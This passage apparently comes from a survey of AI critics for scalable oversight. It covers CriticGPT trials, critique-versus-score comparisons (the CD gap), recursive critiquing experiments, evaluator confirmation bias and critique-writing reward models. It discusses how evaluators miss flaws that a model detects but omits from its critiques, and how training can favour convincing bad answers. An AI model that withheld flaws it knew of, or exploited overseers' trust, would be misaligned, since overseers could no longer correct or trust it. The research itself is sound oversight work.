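The first two rows show that the critiques lowered people's opinion of the model's summaries, but they don't show that the lower opinion was more accurate. This critic writes a complaint even about a perfect answer, and someone who reads eight complaints may rate an answer lower whether or not the complaints are true.

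The other three rows are better evidence, because the person who wrote each misleading answer knew its flaw and judged the other labelers' critiques. The planted-flaw figures each have a standard error of 5 points, so the gap of 18 points is probably real. But labelers who saw eight critiques still missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

With help, labelers wrote more critiques, but the share that were valid barely changed, so the number of invalid ones rose too. The table implies about 0.23 invalid critiques per misleading answer without help and 0.39 with it. Labelers gained about two valid critiques for each additional invalid one.

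Most of the assisted labelers' critiques came straight from the model, and the labelers edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as the unassisted labelers wrote, but their total was only about 50% higher, so they must have written roughly half as many of their own. The model may have already listed the flaws they would have found, or they may have searched less carefully once they had a list. The results don't show which explanation is right.

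### Bugs in code

In the 2024 trial, contractors reviewed code in which an earlier rater had found a bug. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and use reference manuals. In the assisted condition, they started with CriticGPT's critique already in the response box and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. Other contractors then rated the finished critiques in the blind comparisons described earlier.

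Contractors working alone missed the largest number of severe problems, but they invented the fewest bugs and raised the fewest nitpicks. With CriticGPT's help, their critiques became substantially more comprehensive, roughly matching CriticGPT's own. Assisted contractors invented more bugs than those working alone but fewer than CriticGPT did. CriticGPT therefore seems to have found most of the problems, while the contractors improved precision by deleting some of its false comments.

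The paper's abstract and OpenAI's announcement both cite a preference rate of 63%, but the abstract compares CriticGPT with people and the announcement compares it with ChatGPT. Both are right, because the two rates happen to be almost the same:

| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
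| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

OpenAI also wrote that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure is from the second row, so "outperform" means that another contractor preferred their critique. Assisted contractors did no better against unassisted ones than CriticGPT did by itself. A developer who only wanted the critique that raters liked best could have used CriticGPT alone, but would have gotten more invented bugs.

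McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the unassisted contractors did worse than the models. The most important is that they wrote shorter reviews. They also sometimes didn't know a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to find. If short reviews were the main problem, a checklist or better pay for thorough reviews might have closed part of the gap without a critic, but the trial didn't test this.

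### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on "flawless" ChatGPT training data, most of which wasn't code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer, a contractor reviewed that answer with the critique available. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

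The two percentages seem to cover different sets of answers, so they may not show a fourfold improvement. The 24% applies only to answers the critic had flagged, which were probably worse than average, while the 6% appears to apply to "flawless" answers in general. Comparing them requires knowing what share of answers the critic flagged, which McAleese and colleagues don't report. If it flagged half, reviewers would have downgraded at least 12% of all the answers, twice as many as the second look did. If it flagged a quarter, the two methods would have found about the same number of problems, but the critic would still have saved work because people would have had to review only a quarter of the answers.

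The contractors' judgments were also the only test of whether the downgrades were right. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug, but doesn't say how often.

### Choosing the better answer

In RLHF, people mostly compare answers, and finding flaws is useful only if it helps them do that. Both projects tested whether critiques help people choose the better of two answers, and neither found a clear benefit from model-written critiques.

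Saunders and colleagues began their project with this task. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the correct answer and checked whether critiques brought a single person closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, while model-written critiques produced a small one that was within the noise. Assistance also made comparisons faster. The team dropped the task because it needed much more labeling to show an effect.

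Counting a choice as correct only if it agreed with a group of five people may have hidden some of the critiques' benefit. If all five miss a flaw and the critic points it out, the person with the critique makes a better choice but is marked wrong for disagreeing with the group. The success of the human-written critiques suggests that good critiques help people choose, and that the model's critiques weren't yet good enough.

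The 2024 project avoided this problem by using programming competition problems, where tests show which solution works. McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions from ChatGPT and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running any code. They became less accurate as the problems got harder, which should have given a critic plenty of opportunity to help. The critiques improved accuracy slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

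McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison put the critic at a disadvantage. They had to sample many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but the critic got only one attempt at each solution and couldn't spot the bugs. They also used an early critic without the search procedure that later improved CriticGPT. Elasky and colleagues did find large gains in accuracy on programming problems in 2026, as an earlier section describes, but their judges were models.

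### Is a critique easier to judge than an answer?

Critics rest on the premise that a critique is easier to judge than the answer. Saunders and colleagues extend the complexity-theory analogy behind this premise by sorting training methods according to what they ask of the person:

| What the person does | Level |
|---|---|
| Writes the answer | 0 |
| Judges the answer | 1 |
| Judges a critique of the answer | 2 |
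| Judges a critique of that critique | 3 |

In theory, each level covers harder problems than the one below. The earlier formula with an answer $x$ and an objection $y$ corresponds to level 2, and level 3 adds a reply $z$:

$$\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z.\; H(q,x,y,z)$$

In words, there is an answer $x$ such that every objection $y$ has a reply $z$ that the judge $H$ accepts. In the Minecraft example, $x$ is a summary that says the story takes place in a video game, $y$ might be the objection that the passage never mentions a game, and $z$ would quote the last line. The judge only has to check that the line is there.

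Unlike $H$, real labelers make mistakes, and there is no sign in the 2022 data that they make fewer when judging critiques. Two labelers agreed about 75% of the time, whether they compared critiques or answers.

We can get a rough sense of what 75% means by supposing that each pair has a correct ranking and that each labeler independently gets it right with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

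$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.75$$

which gives $p\approx 0.85$. On this assumption, a labeler would misjudge about one comparison in seven, whether comparing critiques or answers.

This is weak evidence against the premise, because ranking two critiques is different from deciding whether either is true. Labelers might agree that two critiques of a summary are both correct and disagree only about which matters more. Checking a critique could also take less time than checking an answer, even if people are no more consistent at it. But the result means that breaking a judgment about a summary into judgments about critiques doesn't make it more objective.

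### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the premise directly, including the third level. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced data annotators, to answer multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, with 64 questions per test.

In this experiment, a "critique" is a comparison of two answers rather than a list of flaws. One person reads two other people's answers and reasoning, compares them, and gives their own answer, which can differ from both. At the next level, someone reads the two answers and two such critiques and gives an answer. The whole chain takes about five people's work, so a fair baseline is to have five people answer separately and take a vote.

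| Test | One person answers | Five people answer and vote | One person compares two answers | One person judges two comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 58.1% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.4% | 85.9% |

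Accuracy rose at each level on every test, and it was always higher in the last column than for the vote of five. Wen and colleagues also tried a vote among people who had each compared two answers, again with about the same total effort. The better of the two votes came within about one question of the last column on four of the five tests. On the fifth, mathematics, the last column was 4 points higher.

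People at the higher levels had more material, so their accuracy alone doesn't show that the judgment was easier. Completion times are more informative. Judging two comparisons of Chinese reading answers took 10.3 minutes, compared with 17.8 minutes for answering the question. Judging was also faster on the other two language-heavy tests, but slightly slower in mathematics.

Wen and colleagues then replaced the human-written answers and critiques with ones from two Qwen2.5 models, and used harder questions that the models answered better than the participants did. The table shows the share of questions that each got right.

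| Test and model | Model alone | Person alone | Person with the model's answers | Person with its critiques too | Person with its critiques of critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B model | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English reading, 7B model | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English reading, 72B model | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

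People who could read the model's answers did better than people or the model alone, and most of the gain came from this step. Adding critiques changed accuracy by +3.1, +1.6, +7.8 and −3.1 points in the four cases, and adding critiques of those critiques lowered it in three of them. Each test had 64 questions, so several of these differences amount to one or two questions.

The choice of questions probably made the task easier for the human evaluators. Wen and colleagues left out every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, two answers from the same model often disagree, which is a sign that something needs checking. In ordinary use, a model may give the same wrong answer every time, so evaluators would have no disagreement to notice.

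Models were much worse than people at these higher levels. When Qwen2.5-14B compared two answers, it was right 98.4% of the time if both were right, 55.5% if only one was, and 1.1% if neither was. It mostly repeated what the two answers agreed on and did little better than guessing when they disagreed.

### Evaluators who trust the answer

People in these experiments had reason to be skeptical of what they read, because labelers in the 2022 trial were looking for flaws and the exam takers often saw two conflicting answers. But someone evaluating a capable model usually expects its answer to be right, which can change how they weigh evidence against it. People tend to favor information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias) and to trust a machine's output too readily (automation bias).

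In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple kinds of assistance overcome this tendency. In both studies, people answered two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery or medicine, and the invented language Lojban. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Its own answers were right 75% of the time.

In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. In the second, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also got a list of points GPT-4 suggested they check.

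| Study | Model alone | People with the model | People with the model and extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation; extra help was arguments for both answers | 75% | 69% | 73% |
| Online research; extra help was a list of points to check | 75% | 74% | 73% |

None of the groups beat the model, so accepting all its answers would have worked at least as well. The conversations improved people's accuracy, which was 55% at first, but mostly by moving them toward the model's answers. In the second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong.

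The list of points to check gave readers suggestions for finding errors, but it didn't state that an answer was wrong and explain why, as a critique would. For example, one question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the list suggested looking up the two Lojban verbs in the answer choices. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one of the six suggestions was likely to lead a reader in the right direction, but often fewer than half were useful in this way.

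The arguments for both answers are closer to a critique, since one of them always opposes the model's preferred answer. People who read them were more accurate when the model was wrong, and they moved less toward its answer. This finding was exploratory, and it hardly affected the overall result because the model was wrong on only one question in four. It matters more for a critic, which is mainly meant to help people when the model is wrong.

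Some people overcame the model's mistakes by questioning it. Each person in the first study got one question that the model had originally answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 still gave the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

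An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 had more hopeful results. People who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than either they or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. They suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy works only when people know things that the model doesn't.

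The transcripts don't prove this explanation, since harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern was also absent on questions about long stories, where prior knowledge doesn't help. But the explanation fits a review that Recchia and colleagues cite, in which Vaccaro and colleagues examined 106 experiments on people working with AI. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

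In *Confirmation Bias*, the peer-reviewed version of the same work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested and say the results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. Their experiments also differ from the critic trials in what people could check. A labeler could look for a missing fact in the passage, and someone reviewing a program could run it, but a person who doesn't know Lojban has to decide which website to believe.

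Evaluators could also be biased toward the critic. Someone who trusts AI too readily may accept a false complaint as easily as a false answer, especially if nobody defends the answer. In the 2022 trial, people saw up to eight complaints about each summary, with no replies. The experiments on confirmation bias didn't test this possibility because none of them used critiques as assistance.

### Training on assisted judgments

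None of these experiments trained a model on the judgments people made with help, so they can't show whether those judgments produce a better model. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test is to run RLHF twice, with and without a critic for the contractors, and compare the code the two resulting models write. They found this too expensive and assumed instead that contractors who catch more bugs produce better training data.

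They also explain that this assumption could fail if a critic removes some human mistakes but adds consistent mistakes of its own. Suppose unassisted raters misjudge 15% of comparisons for unrelated reasons, so their mistakes mostly cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons. With a critic, they misjudge only 8%, but most of those mistakes come from the same false complaint (both figures are invented). CriticGPT's objection to opening a file only for reading, from the file-path example, could be that complaint. The reward model would learn the objection, and a model trained with that reward model would start opening files for writing when it only needed to read them. The assisted labels would be more accurate, but the resulting model could still be worse in this respect.

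OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was beginning to add models like CriticGPT to its labeling process, which would provide the data for such a comparison. McAleese and colleagues noted at the time that few long-term studies had tracked both contractors' productivity and the quality of the final model when this kind of assistance was in everyday use.

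## Critiques compared with scores

Running RLHF twice to compare two kinds of supervision takes a lot of resources, so Saunders and colleagues devised a less demanding check in 2022. They tested whether a model's scores or its written critiques were better for selecting good answers. If selecting by score gives much better answers, the model is detecting flaws that it leaves out of its critiques, and an evaluator who relies on the critiques will miss them.

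### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

The method compares three abilities by the quality of the answers they lead to:

- *Generating* (G): sample one answer and keep it.
- *Discriminating* (D): sample N answers and keep the one that the scorer likes best, which here means the one with the lowest critiqueability score.
- *Critiquing* (C): sample N answers and have the model critique each one. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the mildest critique wins. An invalid critique counts as the mildest of all.

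The difference between D and C is the CD gap. A positive gap means that the scorer picks better answers than the critic does.

Suppose the model writes two summaries of the quiet king's story (the scores and critiques are invented). The first leaves out the video game and has a critiqueability score of 0.85. The second mentions Minecraft but not that the narrator is a child, and it scores 0.30. Choosing the summary with the lower score keeps the second, which is better. The model also critiques both summaries. It writes that the first "should describe the king's clothes", which the evaluator rejects because the story never mentions them, and that the second "should say the narrator is a child", which the evaluator accepts as a minor flaw. Choosing the summary with the milder critique therefore keeps the first, which is worse. The model had detected a problem with the first summary, but its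 critique named the wrong one.

To measure the gain, labelers compare each kept answer with an ordinary sample from the same model. With ties counted as half a win, an ordinary sample wins 50% of the time. Even a perfect judge can't win every comparison, because the ordinary sample is sometimes the very answer that the judge kept. If the ordinary sample is one of the N answers, chosen at random, this happens with probability 1/N, so the highest possible win rate is

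$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\times 1+\frac{1}{N}\times\frac{1}{2}=1-\frac{1}{2N}$$

When a judge picks between two answers and its pick is compared with the first answer, the limit on the win rate is 75%. If the first answer is better on five of ten questions and the second is better on the other five, a perfect judge gets five ties and five wins, or 7.5 out of 10 with a tie counted as half a win. Each wrong choice lowers the total by half a win, because it turns a win into a tie or a tie into a loss. A scorer that chooses wrongly twice gets 65%, and a critic that chooses wrongly three times gets 60%. A 5-point gap in win rate therefore corresponds to a 10-point difference in how often the judge picks the better answer.

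The limit is lower on the artificial tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong and many pairs tie. If a share $p$ of answers is right, a perfect judge choosing between two independent samples picks a right one $2p-p^2$ of the time. Its win rate is $(1+p-p^2)/2$, which is at most 62.5%.

### Results in 2022

Both scoring and critiquing improved on ordinary sampling in every task, except when the model couldn't do the task at all. On summaries, the scorer beat the critic at every model size. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their scoring improved about as much.

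Showing the person more critiques helped, but their choices still seemed to fall short of the scorer's even when they saw all eight critiques of each answer. The critic's method also gained less from having more answers to choose from. Choosing among four answers was consistently better than choosing between two, but choosing among eight may have been worse than among four. With more answers, the critic is more likely to fail to mention the flaw in at least one bad answer.

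The scorer also did better on 3-SAT, the logical formula task. The critic did better on addition, reading comprehension and, according to an appendix, alphabetizing. On most of the artificial tasks, the critic may have improved relative to the scorer as the models grew. The exception was reading comprehension, where the critic was already close to perfect.

The summary results depend on labelers' opinions of which answers are good, and those labelers miss flaws. The scorer learned to predict the same group's judgments. If labelers tend to overlook one kind of flaw, the test doesn't penalize a scorer for overlooking it too, and it gives a critic little credit for pointing it out. The test may therefore make the scorer look somewhat better than it is.

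### Why either one can win

The critic's advantage on addition probably comes from the program that checks its critiques. In the artificial tasks, this program acts as the evaluator and can determine with certainty whether each critique is valid. Suppose the model assigns a 40% chance that a sum is wrong and has weak evidence of an error in the sixth digit. The scorer can only give the 40% estimate. The critic has to name a digit, even with little confidence, and if the guess is right, the program confirms the error and rejects the answer.

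Saunders and colleagues consider this an advantage of keeping a person involved, though they expect it to shrink as models get better at predicting which critiques people will accept. It also depends on a reliable labeler. A labeler who believes a false complaint will reject a good answer, and the artificial tasks leave out that risk.

The scorer's advantage on summaries may come partly from cues unrelated to any particular flaw. For example, the scorer might recognize a labeler's writing style and have learned that this person's summaries tend to have problems. That would improve its guesses without identifying a flaw that a critique could point out. Similarly, most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a certain photo can't be a dog.

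Some of these cues are useful and others are shortcuts, and a score doesn't show which kind the model used. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), researchers altered the text that scoring models received when choosing among solutions to mathematics problems. Shuffling the questions hurt the models' performance most, so the models needed the question to match the solution. But the researchers concluded that the models relied more on the consistency of the text and the flow of the steps than on understanding the problem. Such a model could give a high score to a solution that reads smoothly but proves the wrong thing.

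### Honest and misleading summaries

Saunders and colleagues also tested the two methods without a person checking the critiques. They used the pairs of honest and misleading summaries from their trial with labelers, so the right answer didn't depend on labelers finding the flaw.

The scorer picked the summary with the lower critiqueability score. In the other method, the model wrote N critiques of each summary, and the highest helpfulness score among them measured how bad the summary was. This method also picked the summary with the lower score. It is a simple version of debate in which one side answers, the other objects once, and a model predicts whether a person would accept the objection.

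The second method improved as N grew, but it never matched the direct score and seemed to level off below it. On this task, training an answering model on predicted reactions to critiques would probably work less well than training it on predicted judgments of the answers.

One cause may be that the helpfulness score ignores severity. An honest summary with an obvious small omission can look worse than a misleading one whose serious flaw is harder to confirm. The task also favors the scorer, because labelers' careless mistakes mostly cancel out in training. Saunders and colleagues expect critiques to help more when labelers are all misled in the same direction.

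### What each is good for

Developers have good reasons to prefer a scorer when they only need a ranking. It takes no human time, gives every answer a comparable number, and can use knowledge that nobody can put into words. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach offers no solution when a model can't state what is wrong with an answer, and they think this may be a central difficulty in supervising AI.

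But a scorer trained on human labels learns to repeat the labelers' mistakes. It would learn to approve the code from an earlier section whose security hole nobody had found, while a critic might still be able to describe the hole to a programmer. Saunders and colleagues suggest a test in which experts provide the scorer's labels and less knowledgeable people judge the same answers with a critic's help. If their judgments come close to the experts', the critiques are making up for missing expertise.

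A critique also identifies what to fix in an answer. A person may spend several minutes comparing two answers, but the comparison shows only which one is better. *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small critic for models that call outside programs, such as a flight-booking service. The critic picks the best of several proposed calls, and its comments help the answering model correct a bad one.

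Critiques work as a training signal only if the critic keeps up with the model it criticizes. If the critic can't explain the flaws in the model's bad answers, evaluators who rely on it will approve those answers along with the good ones, and training will then favor whichever bad answers are most convincing. The CD gap matters even if the critic keeps up, because it shows how many detected flaws the evaluator is never told about.

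Saunders and colleagues give a reason to improve critics now, even while scorers pick better answers. They cite Stuhlmüller and Byun's argument for supervising the steps a system takes instead of only its results. Results can be slow or expensive to observe, as with a research plan whose value becomes clear only after five years, so developers will be tempted to train on a convenient substitute. They will also have little idea how the resulting system behaves on new tasks.

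### Models that write a critique and then a score

Newer systems often combine critiques and scores. *Generative reward models* write text about an answer before they judge it. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, that text can include a score, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. One such model, GenRM, derives its score from its probability of answering "Yes", as the 2022 critic did.

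Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, built an early version that shows how the parts fit together. An ordinary reward model is a language model whose final layer, which would normally predict the next word, has been swapped for a small component called a reward head. It reads the question $q$ and answer $a$ once and outputs a number, $r(q,a)$. Ankner and colleagues kept both parts, so that the model first writes a critique $c$ and then outputs $r(q,a,c)$. Training takes three steps:

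1. Fine-tune the language model to imitate critiques written by a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write its own critiques of all the training answers, and put these in place of the larger model's.
3. Train the reward head on these critiques, so that the preferred answer in each pair gets the higher number, while continuing to train the model to write critiques.

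On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, models that wrote a critique before choosing picked the better answer more often than ordinary reward models did, by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points with 70 billion. The gain was smaller when the models chose the best of 16 answers to difficult user requests. The chosen answers won 1.84 points more often with the smaller model and 0.89 points more often with the larger one.

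The same Llama model labeled the preferred answers, wrote the example critiques and judged the final comparison, so part of the gain may come from learning that model's preferences in more detail.

Step 2 was essential. When Ankner and colleagues trained the reward head on the larger model's critiques instead, the win rate for the best of 16 answers fell by 3.31 points for the smaller model and 1.56 for the larger. Those losses are bigger than the gains from adding critiques, so this version did worse than a reward model without critiques. The reward head had learned to depend on good critiques and then received weaker ones.

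Because the model can write a different critique each time, it can also score an answer several times and average the results:

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(q,a,c_k)$$

This raised accuracy on reasoning questions by at most 0.70 points, which is little for several times the computation.

### Does the critique improve the score?

The critique might affect the scores these models give, or it might only comment on a decision the model would have made anyway. One way to find out is to change the critiques and see whether the scores get better or worse. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) trained reward models that read critiques written by other models. The table shows how often a reward model based on LLaMA-7B picked the better answer on three parts of RewardBench.

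| Source of the critiques | Hard chat questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 49.3% | 38.8% | 43.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 67.3% | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 70.0% | 62.7% | 75.0% |

The score depends on the critique. Good critiques raised accuracy on reasoning by 20 points, and poor ones pushed the model's accuracy below chance on all three parts. A larger reward model with 35 billion parameters was less sensitive, scoring 71.8% on reasoning without critiques and 73.9% with those from LLaMA2-7B-Chat. On a fourth part, ordinary chat questions, the smaller model scored between 19% and 25% without critiques and with critiques from every source except LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Scores so far below 50% suggest a problem with that part of the test.

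Human critiques can also be too short to help train a model. *MM-RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model for questions about images. Like Ankner and colleagues' model, it writes a critique and then a score. Training it to write the annotators' brief reasons did not significantly improve it, so the researchers trained it on expanded versions of those reasons.

A second test compares the same model with its written reasoning switched on and off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does this with three small Qwen3 models. Each cell shows accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

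| Judge | Hard chat questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

Reasoning helped most on tasks that required working something out, and it did little on safety. On safety, a written checklist of what counts as a proper refusal did better without any reasoning, reaching 95.3% with the largest model. Reasoning also made that model's verdicts more consistent when the researchers padded the worse answer with extra words. The verdicts were consistent 83.5% of the time with reasoning and 73.9% without it.

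Larger judges gain much less from reasoning first. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of answers about images, it clearly helped models with 8 billion parameters but did little for models with about 30 billion. One of the larger models did slightly worse on open-ended questions, and the researchers suggest that extra reasoning can amplify a judge's biases. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of agents that operate computers, stronger reasoning settings gained a few points for the weakest judge and almost nothing for the best ones. More reasoning effort improved GPT-5.5 only slightly. Law may be an exception, since *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found that reasoning usually helps on legal questions, which need a lot of it.

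Models that output only a score, with no written critique, remain competitive on some benchmarks. *Think Twice* (2025) compares these scorers with models that write critiques on three benchmarks. A scorer with 70 billion parameters had the best result on RewardBench, at 95.1, but got only 70.9 on RM-Bench and 70.5 on RMB. Models that critique before scoring closed some of these gaps but did not consistently beat the scorers. The paper's own 14-billion-parameter model, which reasons in two rounds, got 92.1, 85.9 and 74.7, the best average across the three benchmarks.

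A better score still doesn't guarantee a better critique. Wang and colleagues often found flawed critiques behind correct choices, as an earlier section describes. These results suggest that writing a critique helps a model judge an answer, but that the critique often explains the answer's flaws poorly. That is acceptable when only the score matters, but an evaluator who reads the critique needs a critic whose reasons someone has tested separately. Wang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues in their work on EnGRICH, both got more accurate choices by also rewarding critics for reasons that matched human ones, so accurate scores and sound reasons don't conflict.

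A critic trained to predict scores can also learn to produce them without analyzing the answers. In early experiments for *One Model to Critique Them All*, the critic learned to copy the distribution of scores in its training data. The researchers switched to having it compare two answers, which leaves no score distribution to copy.

### What the writing costs

Writing a critique takes more computation than scoring because a critic has to write its text token by token, while a scorer reads the answer once. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems. Writing 32 solutions to a problem with a 32-billion-parameter model took $2.0\times10^{16}$ arithmetic operations. Scoring all of them added $4.1\times10^{14}$, or 2%. Having a model reason in writing about each solution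 once took $3.1\times10^{16}$, about 76 times as much as scoring and more than writing the solutions. Much of that 76-fold difference comes from model size, since the scorer had 1.5 billion parameters and the model that reasoned in writing was built from a 32-billion-parameter model. When Jayarao and colleagues compared judges of equal size, reasoning less than doubled the computation for the largest one.

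The cheap scorer was a poor judge by itself. Montgomery and colleagues got better results by combining it with a vote, in which each solution's score counts toward its final answer:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} r(s_i)$$

Here $r(s_i)$ is the score of solution $i$ and $a_i$ is its answer. Suppose five solutions answer 12 with scores of 0.1 each, two answer 70 with scores of 0.8 each, and one answers 33 with a score of 0.9. A plain vote gives 12, and choosing the highest-scoring solution gives 33. The weighted vote gives 70, because its scores total 1.6, compared with 0.5 for 12 and 0.9 for 33.

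| How the final answer is chosen | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Plain vote among 32 | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest score among 32 | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote among 32 | 68.8% | 65.0% |

Combining scores and votes beat written checking by up to 15.3 points when both used the same total computation. Scores and votes take less computation than written checks, which leaves more for generating solutions, and a checker can pick a correct answer only if one has been generated. Written checking did better only above about $2.2\times10^{16}$ operations per problem, when extra solutions no longer helped much.

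These comparisons apply to pipelines in which nobody reads the critiques. When people do read them, a critique that saves a reviewer even a few minutes is easily worth about 50 cents, the price of the feedback on an ICLR review. A developer can also save money by asking for critiques only of answers that a scorer flags, but then the critic never examines an answer that the scorer wrongly approves.
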